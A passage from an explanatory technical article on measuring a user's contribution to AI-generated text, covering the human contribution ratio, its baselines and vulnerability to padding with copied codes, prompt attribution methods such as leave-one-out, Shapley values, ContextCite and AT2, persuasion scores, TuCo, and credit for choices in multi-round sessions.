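Calculating the ratio requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often keep private. For closed systems, Xie and colleagues used other models to estimate these probabilities. The ratio then reflects how well the prompt predicts the text under the substitute model, which may assign different probabilities than the model that wrote it. Amin and colleagues had each model score its own outputs, and they warn against comparing scores between models from different families.

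### Why a subject alone earns almost half

A user who names only the subject of a news article gets a surprisingly large share of the credit for it, 49 percent, because the baseline is the model with no prompt. Without a prompt, the next text could be a recipe, a computer program or an email in Finnish. Any request for an English news article rules these out, which makes the article's tokens much more likely even before the subject is taken into account.

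The set-up probably added to the effect. In Amin and colleagues' tests, only the version with the prompt included the chat format, a standard system message, a word limit and an instruction to begin with "News:". The ratio includes the influence of all of these in the user's share.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to this baseline because even the least informative real request describes a task. Let b be such a bare request, for example "Write a news article". The reduction in surprisal then has two parts:

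I(y) − I(y | x) = [I(y) − I(y | b)] + [I(y | b) − I(y | x)]

The first bracket is the reduction in surprisal that any request for a news article would produce, and the second is the further reduction from this user's prompt. Suppose the 300-bit text has a surprisal of 230 bits after the bare request and 210 after the user's actual prompt. The ratio is still 30 percent, but 70 of the 90 bits come from asking for a news article at all. Measured from the bare request, the user's share is 20/230, or about 9 percent.

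Pass treats any fixed background, including a company's system prompt, as part of the model. The background is therefore present in both calculations and cancels out. If it were present only alongside the user's prompt, the user would get credit for what the company specified.

### Predictable defaults count as the user's

The formula also shows why the rest of the percentage is not the model's share. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives

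1 − ratio = I(y | x) / I(y)

I(y | x) is the surprisal that remains when the model has the prompt, and it comes from the points where sampling could have produced something different. The ratio therefore separates the prompt's effect from the remaining chance, with no separate term for the model's habits. A strong habit makes the output more predictable given the prompt, which lowers I(y | x) and raises the user's score.

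Suppose two models receive the same request for a lighthouse poem, and each returns a poem whose surprisal is 300 bits without the prompt. The first model's poems vary a great deal, so its poem still has a surprisal of 210 bits given the request. The second model nearly always writes the same quatrain, so its poem has a surprisal of only 30 bits given the request. The user's share is therefore 30 percent with the first model and 90 percent with the second.

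Temperature can have the same effect. At a temperature of 0, the model returns the same text every time (apart from rounding effects), so p(y | x) is 1 and I(y | x) is 0. Any prompt would then score 100 percent, unless the model would have written the same text without it. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the ratio from the probabilities before the temperature adjustment, and they should state which probabilities they used.

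A memorised song is the extreme case. Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song by title, as in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German lawsuit over lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. If the request lowers the surprisal of the lyrics from 300 bits to 3, the ratio is 99 percent, even though the user supplied only the title and the words came from the model's training data. Pass points out that even a one-token prompt can lower the surprisal by hundreds of bits, and compares this to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message.

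The figure of 300 bits may be too high for a song the model knows well, because the first line could make the rest almost certain even without a prompt. If the first line accounted for 40 bits and the rest for 5, the request would lower the total from 45 bits to 3. The user would be credited with 42 bits instead of 297, but the ratio would fall only from 99 percent to 93 percent.

The ratio can also understate a user's contribution. Sharma and colleagues describe a reviewer who finds several specific faults in a scientific paper and has a model turn the list into a full review. The list makes the faults predictable, but much of the surprisal of a long review comes from its phrasing, which the list doesn't specify. The reviewer did all of the thinking but could still score lower than someone who pasted in a dull text and had the model correct its commas.

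### Copied codes

A random 20-digit number has a surprisal of 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 bits. If a user puts one in the prompt and asks the model to include it, those 66 bits disappear almost completely from I(y | x). Added to the 300-bit text with the short prompt, the number raises the ratio from 30 to 43 percent:

(366 − 210) / 366 = 43%

Nothing else in the text has improved, and the number required no creativity.

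Amin and colleagues tested this trick on seven models, using eight random codes such as "PX-7A9-A11". In one experiment, they added the codes to the end of finished news articles and then changed only the prompt given to the scoring program. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average ratio was 68 percent when that prompt contained the codes and 17 percent when it did not. With different codes of the same form, it was about 43 percent, because even wrong codes made the format predictable. Including the right codes raised the ratio in all 2,100 cases, by an average of 32 to 51 percentage points depending on the model.

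The trick also worked when the models wrote the codes into new articles. With Llama 3.1 8B, articles written from only a title scored 55 percent on average. Adding the eight codes raised this to 75 percent, above the 71 percent for articles written from a summary of the key ideas.

Calculating the ratio also requires the complete prompt. For the articles that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote with the codes, the ratio averaged 85 percent when calculated with the full prompt and 15 percent when calculated without the codes. A company that logs everything sent to its model and a lecturer who sees only the visible request could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

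To explain these results, Amin and colleagues divide a text into passages. Each passage has its own ratio, and the ratio of the whole text is their weighted average:

ratio = w₁ × ratio₁ + w₂ × ratio₂ + …

The weight w of a passage is its share of the text's total surprisal without the prompt, regardless of its length or importance. In the example with the 20-digit number, the original text has a weight of 300/366 and a ratio of 30 percent, and the number has a weight of 66/366 and a ratio of almost 100 percent. Amin and colleagues estimate that their eight codes accounted for about half of the surprisal of a 200-word article.

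Under the formula, such padding raises the score only if the added passage has a higher ratio than the rest of the text. Adding codes raised the score by 14 points for articles written from a title or a subject, by 5 points for those written from a summary, and not at all for polished drafts, which already scored about 85 percent.

Less conspicuous tricks had little effect. Xie and colleagues tested prompts that asked the model to use rare words or imitate human style, and the ratio remained reliable. In a pilot by Amin and colleagues with 60 articles, requiring two particular words, whether rare or common, raised the score by about 3 points, because two words have too little surprisal to change it much.

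Honest users also give models names, dates, quotations and measurements to copy. A random code contributes nothing to a news story, but a sample's code may be essential to a laboratory protocol. Excluding all codes and numbers from the calculation would therefore remove real contributions too. Amin and colleagues recommend reporting how much of the credit comes from each passage, so that readers can judge whether that passage matters. In the example above, the 20-digit number accounts for 66 of the 156 bits credited to the user.

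### When nobody has the prompt

A lecturer may have an essay and no record of any prompt. For this case Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest contribution that a person must have made. Their argument is that if some plausible prompt led to the text, the text can't have been very surprising given that prompt. They therefore replace the unknown I(y | x) with an upper limit of c bits per token:

minimum ratio = 1 − c / (average surprisal per token without a prompt)

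The limit has to be set separately for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B it is about 0.79 bits, so a text that averages 2 bits per token has a minimum ratio of 60 percent, and one that averages 0.6 bits has a minimum ratio of −32 percent. A negative share has no literal meaning. It indicates only that the text was predictable enough for its average to fall below the limit.

Average surprisal is the only property of the text that this formula uses, so the estimate measures how unusual the text is for the model. It doesn't distinguish a person's discovery from nonsense. When Amin and colleagues added eight codes to the articles, the average estimate rose from 36 to 68 percent, and the estimate rose for all 300 articles. Random characters alone would typically score above 90 percent. A student who writes a conventional essay unaided would get a low score because the text is predictable for the model.

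### Models that reason before answering

If a model reasons before it answers, a good hint may also help by shortening the reasoning, which the ratio ignores. Pass includes this saving by adding a charge for computation. Let z be the answer and t the number of reasoning tokens after which the model stops to give it. The difficulty of reaching z in one run is

difficulty = minimum over t of [−log₂ p(z | prompt, first t reasoning tokens) + log₂ cost(t)]

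The value of the prompt is the median difficulty over many runs without it, minus the median over many runs with it. If the value is b bits, producing the same answer without the prompt typically takes 2ᵇ times as much work.

Pass illustrated this with 12 school mathematics problems and a small DeepSeek model, running each problem 64 times with a hint and 64 times without. The hint was the first step of the correct solution. In a problem about birds at a lake, for example, the hint was that 300 birds had doubled to 600 on the second day. For six problems, the hint's value was positive at the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile. In five of those six, the hint made the correct answer less likely when the model had to answer without reasoning first, so a calculation that left out the reasoning would have counted a useful hint as harmful. For the other six problems, the hint's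 effect was harmful, negligible or mixed.

The experiment is small, and an ordinary user could not have given these hints in the same way. Pass inserted them into the model's reasoning because they had much less effect in the user's message.

### Comparing with what other prompts would yield

Several repairs replace the missing prompt with a more realistic baseline. One of them is the average over other people's prompts. If q(x′) is the share of users who send prompt x′, the new baseline is

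p̄(y) = sum over all prompts x′ of q(x′) × p(y | x′)

Information theory defines the baseline for true mutual information in the same way. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) explains that mutual information is the average of the pointwise values.

The new baseline limits how much credit a prompt can earn. The sum includes the user's own prompt x, so p̄(y) is at least q(x) × p(y | x). It follows that

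log₂ [p(y | x) / p̄(y)] ≤ log₂ [1 / q(x)]

A prompt that one user in a thousand sends can add at most 10 bits to the user's share, however long the output is. If one request in a million asks for the famous song, the user who asks for it is credited with at most 20 bits instead of 297. The user's contribution can fairly be described as picking one request out of a million, which takes about 20 bits of information.

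Dividing by the total surprisal would undo much of this correction. Under the new baseline, the lyrics could have a surprisal of about 23 bits, of which 3 remain after the request, so the ratio would still be 20/23, or 87 percent. Reporting the reduction in bits is better than reporting the ratio.

The user also gets little credit for requesting something the model often writes by default. In the earlier comparison of a lighthouse story with a tannery story, asking for a lighthouse adds only about 1 bit to the user's share, because half of the stories have one anyway. If 1 story in 10,000 has a tannery, asking for one adds about 13 bits.

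Averaging over other prompts does not solve the problem of copied codes. Almost nobody else's prompt contains the same 20 random digits, so the copied number still counts as 66 bits. The baseline also requires a realistic sample of other prompts, and the result depends on that sample. A request for a sonnet is less distinctive on a poetry website than among all the requests that ChatGPT receives.

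Sharma and colleagues use the task description as their baseline and compare facts instead of wording. Their method, VOLM, works without the user's prompt. For a news article, it goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a reference article from the headline alone.
2. The model extracts a list of facts from the real article and another from the reference.
3. It writes new articles of the same length from the headline and each list.
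4. A program calculates how surprising these new articles are, given only the headline.
5. If those based on the real article are more surprising, the program removes some facts from both lists and repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. The score is the fraction of the facts that it had to remove before a statistical test no longer found the real article's versions more surprising.

In a test on 100 news articles with Llama 3.1 8B, the median score was 0.7 for articles by people and 0.0 for articles the model had written from the headline. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back, or having a model rewrite them from bullet points, hardly changed the results. The method should therefore be fairer to the reviewer with the list of faults and to people who use a model to translate their own ideas.

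Style still had some influence. Articles by another model, Qwen3 8B, scored between the two groups, as did the model's own articles after a paraphrasing program had disguised them, although neither set contained facts from a person. Stricter rules for extracting facts reduced the gap between the disguised articles and their undisguised versions by 72 percent. The rules allow quantities as part of a fact, so an invented figure would presumably still count as original.

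VOLM also measures something different from the ratio. A person who writes an essay alone can still score 0 if the model would have made the same points. School essays scored lower than news articles in the tests, and Sharma and colleagues suspect this is because the students used fewer little-known facts. The researchers advise against using the score to assess people or prove authorship.

A more direct check for memorised text is to look for the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Sharma and colleagues describe one such test, the Adversarial Compression Ratio, which counts a text as strongly memorised if a short prompt is enough. If a text meets this criterion, a high human contribution ratio may reflect the model's memorisation rather than the user's contribution.

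Padding no longer affects the measurement if a program can check the result. For a mathematical proof, Pass replaces the exact text with the verdict "accepted" and compares how much computation the model typically needs to reach it with and without a hint. If a hint reduces the median from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, its value is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A random number in the prompt no longer adds to the user's share just because the model copies it. No such checker exists for a poem, so Pass suggests having a model rewrite the text so that only its meaning survives, but has not tested this.

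### Who supplied the prompt

All versions of the ratio assume that the prompt came from the user. A likelihood can't show whether someone wrote a draft, copied it from a website or had another model produce it. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest keeping certified records of the original input, or having the provider do the calculation while the model generates the text. They claim to measure only informational contribution, which they distinguish from creativity and authorship.

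Amin and colleagues show that better models can't remove this uncertainty. Suppose a polished essay scores 90 percent, but either the student or another model, in an earlier conversation, could have written the draft in the prompt. The student's true contribution is then 90 percent or 0. A lecturer who assumes 45 percent would be off by 45 points either way, and any other guess could be off by more. Revision histories and authenticated logs can narrow the possibilities.

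A complete log also makes it possible to add up several rounds. Pass proposes calculating the value of each message given everything before it, then adding the values. The sum leaves out the information that users add by selection, such as when they keep one of several drafts. It also leaves out the work that went into the messages, so a hint that took a week to find can be worth as many bits as a lucky guess.

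## Tracing an output to parts of the prompt or to what the model already held

The human contribution ratio measures the influence of the prompt as a whole. But a prompt may contain a question, an instruction about tone and a long pasted article, and the reply may depend almost entirely on one sentence of the article. Attribution methods score each part of a prompt for its influence on a finished output. Related measures compare the prompt's effect with what the model would have answered anyway.

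*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the text that led a model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a fact wrong, the sentence contributed to the error without supporting it. Methods that train chatbots to cite sources aim for citations that support the answer, so these citations are weak evidence of what influenced it.

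### Removing one part at a time

The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, deletes one part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the output becomes. If y is the finished output and x₋ᵢ is the prompt x without part i, then

effect of part i = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | x₋ᵢ)

A program obtains both probabilities in the same way as for the surprisal calculation.

Suppose a user pastes in a bus company's notice and asks when the last bus leaves. The model answers "22:40", which had a probability of 80 percent. Deleting the sentence that gives the time lowers that probability to 5 percent, so the sentence's effect is log₂(0.80/0.05), or 4 bits. Deleting a sentence about refunds leaves the probability at 80 percent, so that sentence's effect is 0.

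Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every part, which takes a lot of computation when the parts are single words in a long document. It also fails when the prompt contains the same information twice. If the notice repeats the time in a table, deleting either the sentence or the table leaves the other in place, so both score about 0 even though the answer came from them.

### Two instructions that work only together

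Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose a user asks for an invitation to a garden party and adds two instructions:

- A: Print every code word in capitals.
- B: Treat "garden" as a code word.

Instruction A has no effect alone, because there are no code words. Instruction B has none either, because the prompt attaches no consequence to being a code word. With both, the invitation contains "GARDEN". Let v be the probability of the capitals, simplified to 0 or 1:

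| Instructions in the prompt | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |

Removing either A or B from the full prompt lowers v from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the two instructions together change v by only 1. If the tester instead adds each instruction alone to the bare request, both score 0.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over every order in which the parts could be added. If A comes first, it adds 0 and B then adds 1. If B comes first, B adds 0 and A adds 1. Each instruction therefore gets ½. For a prompt with n parts, the value of part i is

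φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, the values always add up to the difference between the result with all the parts and the result with none, which is 1 in this case.

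The same rule would give a single answer in the earlier case of the tenant's letter, where the formal prompt contributed 2 or 6 points depending on the order of the changes. The prompt's Shapley value is the average, 4, and the model's is the average of 2 and −2, which is 0. These values add up to the total change, but averaging is a convention and doesn't reveal a true order.

Shapley values can also fail to show a difference that matters to the user. Suppose the prompt says "Write 'garden' in capitals" at the beginning and again at the end. Either instruction is enough, so single removal gives each a score of 0. Shapley values give each ½, the same as in the code-word case, where dropping one instruction would spoil the result.

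Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of parts, and 20 parts have more than a million combinations, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample. With few parts, the method is practical even for single words. For example, *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute changes in a model's accuracy to individual adjectives in a prompt.

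Some methods score combinations directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time treat "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. SPEX searches for such combinations, assuming that only a few matter. It needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too, and used this to reduce the number of runs about tenfold.

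### Fitting a formula to many removals

ContextCite estimates the influence of many sentences from relatively few runs:

1. Split the pasted text into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability p of the original response. Repeat this with new random deletions, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each p to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1.
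4. Fit the formula log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses a variant called LASSO, which sets most weights to exactly 0. This works because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

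A sum of separate weights cannot represent the code-word case. The best such formula for the four values of v in the table is

v ≈ −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B

where A and B are 1 when the instruction is present. It predicts 0.75 for both instructions and 0.25 for either one alone, and it explains two thirds of the variance in v. A formula with the product A × B would explain all of it. In tests on four sets of data, Butler and colleagues found that including combinations improved this explained share, on average, by about 15 to 25 percent over separate weights.

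ContextCite leaves the user's question in place in every run and scores only the pasted material. In the bus example, it would score the sentences of the notice, which the bus company wrote, but not the user's one sentence.

### Gradients and attention

Removal methods need many runs because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. A program with access to the model's internal numbers can estimate influence from one or two passes.

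A gradient measures how fast the log-probability of the output would change if the numbers that represent a prompt token changed very slightly. A sentence's score is usually the sum of the absolute values of these rates over all its tokens. But deleting a sentence is a large change, and the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of deletion well. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) warns that gradients can underestimate the effects of deletion for this reason.

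Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The model has many components, called attention heads, and each computes its own weights. Averaging the weights over all heads takes little compute but gives an unreliable score. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, this average performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

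In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) improved the method by learning how much weight to give each attention head. They ran 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples and chose the weights that best predicted the effects. Their method, AT2, was as accurate as removal methods and more accurate than gradients or averaged attention. In one test, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of a football game and correctly answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 gave high scores to words about the field goals, while averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

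Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of one run, while a removal method of similar quality takes at least 32 runs. AT2 therefore uses less compute in total after about 2,000 attributions.

AT2 can also trace an answer to the reasoning that a model generated before it. But the reasoning depends on the prompt, so AT2 may credit a sentence of reasoning with the influence of an instruction that the sentence repeats. If a tester deletes the instruction but keeps the reasoning, the answer may stay just as likely, and the user's influence will look smaller than it was.

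### Checking an attribution

One way to check a set of scores is to delete the k highest-scoring parts together:

top-k drop = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without the top k parts)

A larger drop means the method has better identified the parts that mattered. Another check deletes random sets of parts and, for each deletion, adds up the scores of the parts that remain. If the scores are good, the response should be more likely when this sum is higher. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities, and it equals 1 if the sums rank all the deletions in the right order.

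Both checks favour methods that resemble them. With k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop, because leave-one-out measures exactly that. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore added a check based on correct answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions on computer security, each with a text made from six passages, and compared accuracy with all, none and some of the passages:

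usefulness = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

The combined score is the square root of usefulness times necessity. The table gives the range over three models for k = 3. The correlations also cover news summarisation and two kinds of question answering.

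| Method | How it scores parts | Correlation with random deletions | Combined accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | formula fitted to random deletions | 0.77–0.97 | 0.38–0.56 |
| AttriBoT | fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.75–0.94 | 0.42–0.43 |
| TracLLM | search combined with leave-one-out scores | 0.64–0.82 | 0.53–0.66 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style scores from internal representations | 0.11–0.56 | 0.13–0.53 |

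ContextCite had the highest correlation for every model and task, but TracLLM came first on the accuracy check in seven of nine combinations of model and k. A method can therefore predict changes in probability very well and still be mediocre at finding the passages a model needs to answer correctly.

The recent methods that need the least computation use attention weights. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained one for models that choose among fixed answers without writing text. It makes each decision take 2 to 7 percent longer. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long. The difference can be similar in longer conversations, where each ContextCite attribution takes 64 runs over the conversation, according to *Tokengeist* (2026), compared with a single call for methods based on attention.

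Jevidence also matched human annotations of the relevant evidence better than leave-one-out did, especially where the text contained the evidence twice or the model could answer without the text. But Jevidence is designed to find evidence for the right answer, and it often did so even when the model had answered wrongly. It is therefore useful for checking facts but a poor measure of what influenced the model's answer.

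Liaw and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to estimate all leave-one-out effects within a permitted error, using a number of runs that depends on that error and not on the length of the prompt. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. The guarantee holds only if the combined effects of many tokens fade quickly enough. The researchers found signs of this in a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

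### Facts that the model already knew

When a pasted fact is also in the model's training data, deleting it from the prompt changes little because the model can still draw on what it learned in training. Removal methods can therefore miss the fact's role in the output. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage about an older version of pandas, a software library. The passage supports the model's answer, but it can get a low score because the model may know the same thing from training.

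To study this, they trained three models further on a set of documents and compared attributions before and after. Half of the passages in the test prompts came from those documents and half from documents the models had never seen. The similarity between attribution rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Three of the four methods also gave lower scores after training.

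The researchers then used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned. The best of the four methods was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. None of the methods was designed for this task, so the researchers had to add rules for turning scores into guesses, and other rules might do somewhat better. Still, a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content, and these scores couldn't be used to distinguish the two.

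Whether the low score is an error depends on what it is meant to measure. Trinh and colleagues consider it an error because the passage contains knowledge that the answer needs. But as a measure of how much difference the user made, a low score is correct, because the answer would have been much the same without the passage. It would mislead only a reader who took it to mean that the passage was irrelevant.

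### How far a context moves the model's answer

Instead of ranking passages, some researchers measure how far a context moves the model's answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a persuasion score for a context c and a question q:

persuasion(c, q) = sum over answers a of p(a | c, q) × log₂[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

They use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Their p(a | q) is the probability of the answer averaged over possible contexts, much like the average over other users' prompts in the surprisal calculation. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time on average, but only 20 percent of the time after a particular sentence. The sentence's persuasion score is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2), or 1.2 bits.

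The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and averages the persuasion scores of all contexts:

susceptibility(q) = sum over contexts c of p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

This is the mutual information between context and answer. It is 0 if no context makes a difference, and it equals the entropy of the answers if the context fully determines them.

The experiment covered 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. For each, the researchers took 50 real people, places or things and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They measured how 600 short statements affected the answers of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Statements that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than others for at least 95 percent of open questions. Adding "definitely" often made a statement more persuasive for yes-or-no questions, but seldom for open ones.

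In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a subject and its correct answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). A sentence added by a user may therefore affect the answer more if it is about an obscure village than if it is about Paris. The scores were based on only the first token of each answer, and would change with a different set of statements.

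The persuasion score also has no direction. It rises when a context moves the model towards the user's preferred answer and when it moves the model away. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add a target:

targeted persuasion = W(answers without the context, target) − W(answers with the context, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The tester chooses how far apart the answers are. The basic version treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, and the score is the increase in the probability of the target answer.

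Suppose a user wants a model to rate a film 9 on a scale from 0 to 9. Without a review in the prompt, the model gives 3 half of the time and 5 the other half. With a favourable review, it always gives 7. The basic score is 0, because the model never gives a 9. If the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9, adding the review reduces the average distance to the target from 5/9 to 2/9, so the targeted score is 0.33.

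Nguyen and colleagues applied this version to 1,000 films and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One or two negative reviews moved the ratings further than the same number of positive reviews, but the difference disappeared as the number approached ten. They also placed a single negative review at different positions among nine positive ones, and it had an unusually strong effect more often at the beginning or end than in the middle. This pattern didn't appear in the model's most likely rating, because the probabilities could shift without changing which rating was most likely.

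A more practical test examined the instructions researchers write for models that label data. The model placed sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with experts' ratings as the target. Adding detailed definitions of the terms produced average scores of only 0.011 for social issues and 0.016 for economic ones. Adding five rated examples moved the model towards the experts on social issues (0.062) and away from them on economic ones (−0.072). Ratings of individual sentences shifted more than these small averages suggest, but in both directions, so a long and careful instruction can affect the output without giving its author much control over it.

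The targeted score needs a finite list of possible answers. It suits ratings and multiple-choice questions, but nobody can list every possible essay.

### Dividing the model's side between stages of training

What a model already held before it received the prompt comes from pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from the web and other collections. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes when a model processes a particular prompt.

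A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds a list of numbers to a running total. At each layer, the method gives the current total to the corresponding layers of the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model:

pre-training component = output of the pre-trained layer

fine-tuning component = output of the fine-tuned layer − output of the pre-trained layer

It adds up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt. With |…| for the sum of the absolute values in a list, the tuning contribution is

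TuCo = |total fine-tuning component| / (|total pre-training component| + |total fine-tuning component|)

In a toy model with two layers, each component is a list of two numbers. If the pre-training components are (3, 0) and (1, 4), their total is (4, 4), with a size of 8. If the fine-tuning components are (1, 0) and (−1, 2), their total is (0, 2), with a size of 2. TuCo is 2/(8 + 2), or 20 percent. The 1 and the −1 cancel, so fine-tuning can be active in individual layers without adding to the score.

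Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 to test whether it affects behaviour. In Llama 2 13B, increasing the component by 25 percent raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 percent. Across 23 tests of personality and political views, choosing the factor to maximise a behaviour raised it by 1.6 to 5.2 percent on average, depending on the model, and choosing the factor to minimise the behaviour lowered it by 2.8 to 25.2 percent.

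For eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat between a person and an assistant had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89 percent of the time. The figure for the ninth, a version of Zephyr, was 63 percent. Prompts designed to get around safety training tended to score lower than ordinary versions of the same requests.

A summary for general readers describes *TuCo* as a percentage that shows how much the instruction data shaped a response, for example 30 percent. This description can mislead because the other 70 percent is attributed to pre-training and none to the user, even though both components depend on the prompt. The score also measures the size of internal signals, which can differ from their effect on the output. When the researchers put more examples of refusals before a harmless question, TuCo rose while the difference between the two models' final internal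 states at first fell.

TuCo also does not apply to single features of a text. It could not show whether a poem's rhymes came from pre-training or fine-tuning, because it gives one number for the whole step. Calculating it requires the internal numbers of both versions of the model, so it cannot be used on most commercial systems.

### Why the scores don't give the user's share

Most attribution scores only compare parts of a prompt with one another, even when they are scaled to add up to 100 percent. A sentence that gets 60 percent of the credit accounts for 60 percent of the scored parts' combined effect on the output, and that combined effect may be small.

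Shapley values can be linked to a total if v is the log-probability of the output, every part of the prompt counts as a part, and the starting point is no prompt at all. The values then add up to

log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y) = I(y) − I(y | x)

which is the numerator of the human contribution ratio. In the earlier example of a 300-bit text, the short prompt accounted for 90 bits. If one sentence of that prompt has a Shapley value of 60 bits, it supplied two thirds of the prompt's effect and one fifth of the text's surprisal. The remaining 210 bits still don't measure the model's contribution, and copied codes still inflate the total.

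A tester with the complete input could add up the attribution scores separately for the user's own sentences, pasted articles, search results and the system prompt. The bus company's notice would then no longer count as the user's contribution. A user who cannot see the system prompt cannot remove it, so its influence stays hidden in every score the user calculates.

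## Measuring the user's part in long sessions and agents' work

The measurements so far cover one reply at a time. But much work with AI happens in sessions, where a user and a model exchange many messages, or an agent (a model that can use tools and act repeatedly) works for hours on one instruction. The user's later prompts respond to what the model has already written, and the user keeps some outputs and discards others. An agent also takes many steps that nobody prompted.

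### When the model shapes the next prompt

Let uₜ be the user's message in round t and yₜ the model's reply. The probability of a whole session is

p(session) = product over all rounds t of p(uₜ | everything before) × p(yₜ | everything before, uₜ)

A program can read the second factor from the model, but nobody can calculate the first, because the probabilities of what a person will type next are unknown. The missing factor matters because a user's message can contain ideas that came from the model.

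Suppose a user asks for ten names for a bakery, then picks one from the model's list by writing "Use Hearthside and design the sign". Picking one of ten names takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but a calculation that ignored the earlier exchange might credit the user with 20 bits for the name. Pass's method avoids this error because it values each message given everything before it, and the list is part of that history with or without the message. The method fails if the user opens a new conversation and types the name there, unless someone links the two records.

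### What choosing adds

Choosing among outputs can add only a limited amount of information. If a single draw produces a particular output with probability p(y), then N independent draws include it with a probability of at most N × p(y). Even a user who picks it whenever it appears makes it at most N times as likely, so

information from choosing ≤ log₂ N

Keeping one of twenty poems therefore adds at most 4.3 bits. The average is lower. If the user always keeps the output that ranks highest on some scale, and there are no ties, the average is

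log₂ N − [(N − 1)/N] × log₂ e

where e is about 2.718. For four outputs this gives 0.92 bits instead of 2, because a single random draw would often have been nearly as good as the best of four.

The limit depends heavily on whether the program builds on each choice. Suppose a user enters 624 prompts, the number at issue in the copyright case *Allen v. Perlmutter*, and each returns four images. If the user looks through all 2,496 images at the end and keeps one, the choice adds at most log₂ 2,496, or 11.3 bits, and a random three-digit number contains almost as much. If the user instead picks one image in every round and the program builds the next four from it, each round adds up to 2 bits. The limit is then 624 × 2 = 1,248 bits, about 110 times as high for the same number of prompts and images.

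A chain of choices rarely carries the maximum number of bits. If nine out of ten users would pick the same image in a batch, perhaps because the other three have a visible fault, the choice carries only about 0.6 bits on average. Later rounds can also overwrite earlier choices, so little of the twelfth choice may survive in the final picture. These figures exclude the wording of the prompts, which can add much more, as with the short prompt that lowered a text's surprisal by 90 bits.

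The following records help to show which calculation applies:

| Record | One choice at the end | A chain of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each round | text only | text and an image from the round before |
| History of each image | no earlier image | a link to the image it came from |
| User's actions | downloads one image after the last round | selects an image before each new round |
| Rejected images | needed to count N | needed to count the options in each round |

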